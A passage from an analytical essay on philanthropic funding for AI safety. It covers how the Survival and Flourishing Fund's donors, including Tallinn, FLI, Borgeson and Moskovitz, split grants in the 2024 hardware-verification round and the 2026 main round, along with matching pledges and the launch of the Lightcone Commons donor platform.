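FLI and Borgeson each gave a round sum, so they probably fixed their budgets beforehand. Tallinn's four grants all went to companies, while FLI's five went to universities and non-profits, including Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Borgeson contributed to all nine grants, but put 83% of his money into the companies.

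SFF did not explain the division in its announcement, but the most likely reason is the recipients' legal form. In 2023-H2 SFF had ruled out FLI money for companies and left them largely or wholly to Tallinn. The same arrangement would explain FLI's choices in 2024. It does not by itself explain why Tallinn gave nothing to the universities, since he funded several university laboratories in that year's main round. He may have left them to FLI because FLI could not pay for the companies. The simulation would probably not separate companies from universities so neatly, but Funders could do so in their final adjustments.

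Five recipients thus received no money from Tallinn in this round. The only clear earlier case of this in SFF's table is the Future of Humanity Foundation, which received $10,000 from McCaleb in 2020. Two of the five received far more from Tallinn through other channels than they did from their FlexHEG grants. According to the table, he gave Mila $4 million and the Center for AI Safety about $2.4 million in 2024 through the Initiative Committee and the main round.

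The three university grants are the best candidates in the round for work that went ahead because Tallinn was not the only Funder. They came to just over $1 million, almost all of it from FLI, and none of these universities received another SFF grant between 2022 and 2026. Tallinn could have afforded these grants himself, though. He spent another $900,000 on developing FlexHEGs in 2024 through the Initiative Committee, including $500,000 for the company Saturn Data.

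### Early results

The 12-month target meant that the first prototypes were due around the end of 2025. TamperSec is developing sealed enclosures that protect AI hardware from physical interference. In a recruitment notice on LessWrong, jonathan h described a product that would stop attackers from making tiny changes to a chip to steal an AI model or switch off the rules built into the hardware. The company was looking for two engineers and someone to develop the business. In 2026, SFF recommended TamperSec for a further grant from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

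Researchers working on other ways to verify AI agreements have begun to cite such enclosures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves groups of AI chips. It lists tamper-proof enclosures among the possible methods and cites a 2026 work by Happel, who may be the "jonathan h" who posted TamperSec's notice. If so, the enclosure is probably TamperSec's. A citation is weak evidence of success, because it does not show that the device can withstand a determined attack.

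The overall design has also become more detailed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a three-part technical report, covers both new chips and modifications to existing ones. One option adapts the component that connects a chip to its network so that it can enforce the rules. The report also gives an example of many chips jointly counting the operations used in a training run. SFF did not list any of the nine grants as support for this report, so it may be independent of the round.

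Outsiders may find some of the funded work hard to judge. SFF required recipients to publish their designs under open licences by default, but it allowed exceptions for parts that reveal tampering, such as TamperSec's main product, because publication could help attackers defeat them.

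## Dustin Moskovitz in the 2026 round

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Borgeson returned in 2025, and Tallinn was again the only Funder. SFF tried to bring in other people's money in two ways that year. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them. SFF also introduced matching pledges, which make part or all of a grant depend on what the recipient raises elsewhere.

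### Matching pledges

A matching pledge has a rate and a ceiling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives 0.5, 1 and 3 as example rates. At a rate of 3, Tallinn pays three dollars for every dollar from outside donors, so a recipient with a $300,000 pledge has to raise $100,000 to collect all of it, compared with $600,000 at a rate of 0.5.

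Applicants could choose to receive some or all of their funding in this form. Doing so improved their chances, because the software raised their evaluation by counting the outside donations as part of what the grant would achieve. That boost is justified only if the match attracts people who would not otherwise have given.

The largest pledge of 2025 went to MIRI. SFF recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, made up of a $1.392 million matching pledge and a $215,000 Speculation Grant. MIRI's fundraiser then brought in about $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching. The matching total is almost the whole recommendation, so MIRI probably had to match the Speculation Grant too, a condition SFF attached to $0.88 million of Speculation Grants in the round.

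The donors of the $1.8 million gave it directly to MIRI. They did not become SFF Funders, and their money does not appear in SFF's table. They had no say in how much each Recommender directed, and they affected Tallinn's money only by releasing what he had already promised to MIRI.

### The 2026 Main Round

When SFF invited applications for 2026, it again named Tallinn as the only Funder. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the Main Round would distribute $14 million to $28 million. The final figure was $63.64 million, and SFF's table lists Dustin Moskovitz as a second source of money.

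Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He is one of the largest donors to AI safety, mostly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. SFF's table divides the round as follows.

| Source | Total of the rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | $29.0 million | 46% |
| Tallinn, outright | $25.1 million | 40% |
| Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.0 million | 14% |
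| Total | $63.1 million | 100% |

The rows add up to $0.5 million less than the announced figure. In 2025 a gap of similar size came from Speculation Grants that were larger than the final recommendations, and that probably happened here too.

Moskovitz gave more than three times as much in this one round as McCaleb, the Casey and Family Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Borgeson had given in all their rounds together. His money only partly explains why the round exceeded the estimate, because Tallinn's $34.1 million, including pledges, was already $6 million above the top of it. Tallinn had given almost the same amount in 2025, $34.3 million with a similar share in pledges, so Moskovitz's money seems to have been added to a steady budget from Tallinn. Tallinn might still have given more in 2026 as the only donor, since he had given far more in the 2025 round than in the main round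 of 2024.

Moskovitz probably joined after applications opened, as the Casey and Family Foundation and the Future of Life Institute seem to have done in earlier rounds. Applications were due on 22 April. By July, Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender for the fourth time, knew that the round had more money than before. His *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) does not name the source, and the higher estimate for the round could explain his remark about the money.

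Mowshowitz also thought the applicants were much better than in the past, and would have welcomed far more money for his choices than the round was going to have. In 2021, he had thought SFF arguably had too much money for the available projects. A new Funder in 2026 was therefore joining a round in which at least one experienced evaluator saw plenty of unfunded work. But the Recommenders faced more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and Mowshowitz found it impossible to keep track of them all.

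SFF planned three smaller rounds for the same year, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each was to distribute $2 million to $4 million and have its own Recommenders. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November, but in mid-November its website listed only the Main Round as final. In its call for applications, SFF named Tallinn as the Funder of all three rounds. This is weak evidence that he will be the only donor, because the call was wrong about the Main Round's donors.

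### How the two Funders divided their money

Tallinn is a source for all 115 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the Main Round, and Moskovitz is a source for 70 of them. In 50 of those 70, Moskovitz gave more than Tallinn gave outright, and in 19 he gave over ten times as much.

| Recipient | Moskovitz | Tallinn, outright | Tallinn, pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $3,011,000 | $178,000 | $493,000 |
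| Effective Institutions Project | $1,723,000 | $133,000 | $336,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | $1,541,000 | $29,000 | $277,000 |
| Dovetail | $1,000,000 | $19,000 | none |
| Atlas Computing | $727,000 | $2,049,000 | none |
| Oath Technologies | $243,000 | $2,732,000 | none |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $3,000 | $429,000 | $650,000 |
| METR | none | $775,000 | $1,426,000 |
| AI Futures Project | none | $1,305,000 | none |
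| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | none | $807,000 | none |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | none | $552,000 | $274,000 |

METR began as the Alignment Research Center's Evals team. The AI Futures Project forecasts the development of AI and wrote the scenario "AI 2027".

Speculation Grants may be one reason why Moskovitz is never the only funder of a grant. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so most recipients would already have received some of Tallinn's money by the time Moskovitz made his decisions. This cannot be the whole reason. Tallinn's share of the grant to Modeling Cooperation, for example, is only $2,000, while the smallest Speculation Grant in the 2025 results was $10,000.

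Tallinn made all the matching pledges. In 22 entries, he made a pledge to an organisation that also received a grant from Moskovitz, which raises the question of whether Moskovitz's grant can release Tallinn's pledge. If it can, Lightcone may have earned its $493,000 without finding any new donors. SFF describes the pledges as matching "outside donations", which would normally exclude money from a Funder in the same round.

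### Why the two patterns differ

In the 2024 hardware round, the Future of Life Institute left Tallinn to fund the companies, apparently because of their legal form. In 2026, Moskovitz gave to several companies, including TamperSec ($324,000) and Apollo Research ($306,000), which tests whether AI models deceive their users. Legal form therefore cannot explain which grants he funded.

Existing support from Coefficient Giving may explain why Moskovitz gave nothing to some organisations, but he did not skip every organisation it had funded. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he gave neither of them anything through SFF. It had also funded Epoch AI, FAR AI and SecureBio, which together received $2.2 million from him in this round.

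Tallinn and Moskovitz may have divided the grants this way because they trusted the Recommenders differently, but differences in trust could produce almost any division, and there is no direct way to check this without the trust settings. Another possibility is that Tallinn cut his own grants where Moskovitz was willing to pay, which can be partly tested against Tallinn's grants from the year before. Tallinn's figures in this table include pledges.

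| Recipient | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 | Both, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Payor's research | $202,000 | $9,000 | $198,000 | $207,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $104,000 | $771,000 | $875,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $65,000 | $435,000 | $500,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $572,000 | $10,000 | $465,000 | $475,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $482,000 | $1,360,000 | $1,842,000 |
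| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | $355,000 | $1,246,000 | $1,601,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $671,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |

Payor, a formal verification researcher, received almost the same amount in both years, but Moskovitz paid nearly all of it in 2026. FAR AI's total also barely changed. Moskovitz seems to have taken over funding that Tallinn had been providing to these two. Palisade, the Oxford lab and Lightcone received much more than before, even though Tallinn gave each of them less.

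The same tendency appears across the round. Tallinn had supported 29 of Moskovitz's recipients in 2025, and his giving to them fell from $13.1 million that year to $8.4 million in 2026. His giving to 16 repeat recipients that Moskovitz did not fund rose from $8.2 million to $9.7 million. Since Tallinn's total was nearly unchanged, he had more left for other projects. He gave a combined $4.8 million to Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, neither of which had received a grant in the 2025 round.

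Other causes could have contributed. SFF changes its Recommenders from round to round, an organisation's needs can shrink, and Tallinn might have lost interest in some of these recipients before Moskovitz arrived. But the near-identical totals for Payor and FAR AI are what one would expect if two Funders were sharing the cost.

### Why Moskovitz might have chosen SFF

Moskovitz used SFF even though he already had a large professional grantmaker. The most likely explanation starts in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, withdrew from several causes it had funded through Open Philanthropy. One was the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong, and Lightcone lost a major source of money as a result.

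Lightcone then received the most money from Moskovitz in the SFF round. In its previous fundraiser, it had estimated needing about $2 million to keep operating through 2026, and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Moskovitz's grant alone was one and a half times the $2 million estimate. He also gave $1.9 million to two life-extension groups, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death. These choices suggest that he wanted to support work outside Coefficient Giving's usual programmes, and SFF had Recommenders who knew the applicants.

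Moskovitz's return through SFF makes more sense if Good Ventures withdrew mainly because of the time and staff it takes to evaluate such projects and answer for them. Protecting its reputation seems less likely to have been the main reason, because SFF's public table lists Moskovitz's name beside every grant.

Moskovitz could support organisations he had already chosen without going through SFF. He gave MIRI $10 million separately, and MIRI has no grant of its own in SFF's 2026 results. A shared evaluation process is more useful for small applicants, because investigating a grant can cost a lot compared with the grant itself. Half of Moskovitz's 70 grants were below about $245,000. His grants to well-known organisations such as Epoch AI are harder to explain this way, since Coefficient Giving could have made them.

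### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026 Habryka made a version of SFF's method available to other donors. His platform, Lightcone Commons, is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), donors can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money. They can also bring their own evaluators, which SFF's smaller Funders apparently could not do.

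Each donor ranks the evaluators and projects they want to fund and decides how much each should receive before money would be better spent on the next. When several donors want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one donor has a budget of $10 million and another has $5 million. The larger donor wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and the smaller donor up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays $66,667 and the smaller donor pays $33,333. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings their total to $83,333.

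Without the smaller donor, the project would have received $100,000, all from the larger one. The smaller donor's $83,333 therefore gives the project $50,000 more and frees $33,333 for the larger donor's next priority. If their wishes were reversed, the project would receive $150,000 with or without the smaller donor, whose whole contribution would reduce the amount the larger donor gives the project.

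Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. The platform keeps 3% of the grant amount, and evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. Donors have two months to pay after approving their final allocations, and Habryka bars anyone who misses that deadline from future rounds.

At the launch, Habryka published a tentative list of the first round's backers:

| Backer | Planned amount |
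|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. His $5 million may have been needed to secure Tallinn's $10 million, because the other backers' minimum or approximate amounts add up to $9.3 million, just short of what Tallinn required before giving.

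Tallinn's condition works much like a matching pledge, although Habryka decided to drop the special treatment that SFF's software gives such pledges. Evaluators on the new platform judge for themselves whether a match would bring in extra money. One SFF grantee welcomed the change in a comment on the launch post, saying that much matching does not really attract new donations. The grantee added that it would be strange to count a Coefficient Giving grant as a match for money Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons, since both come from him.

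Habryka also removed the rule that every evaluator must look at every application. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator, planned to ignore applications outside his main interests, which should relieve some of the strain he saw at SFF. The new platform differs less from SFF in who gives the advice, since Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were both SFF Recommenders in 2025. Habryka is an evaluator himself and selects the others, except those whom donors bring.

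Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants. Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Donors could change their budgets or withdraw until they approved their final allocations. He planned to announce the next set of grants in January 2027 and hoped to move to monthly rounds after that.
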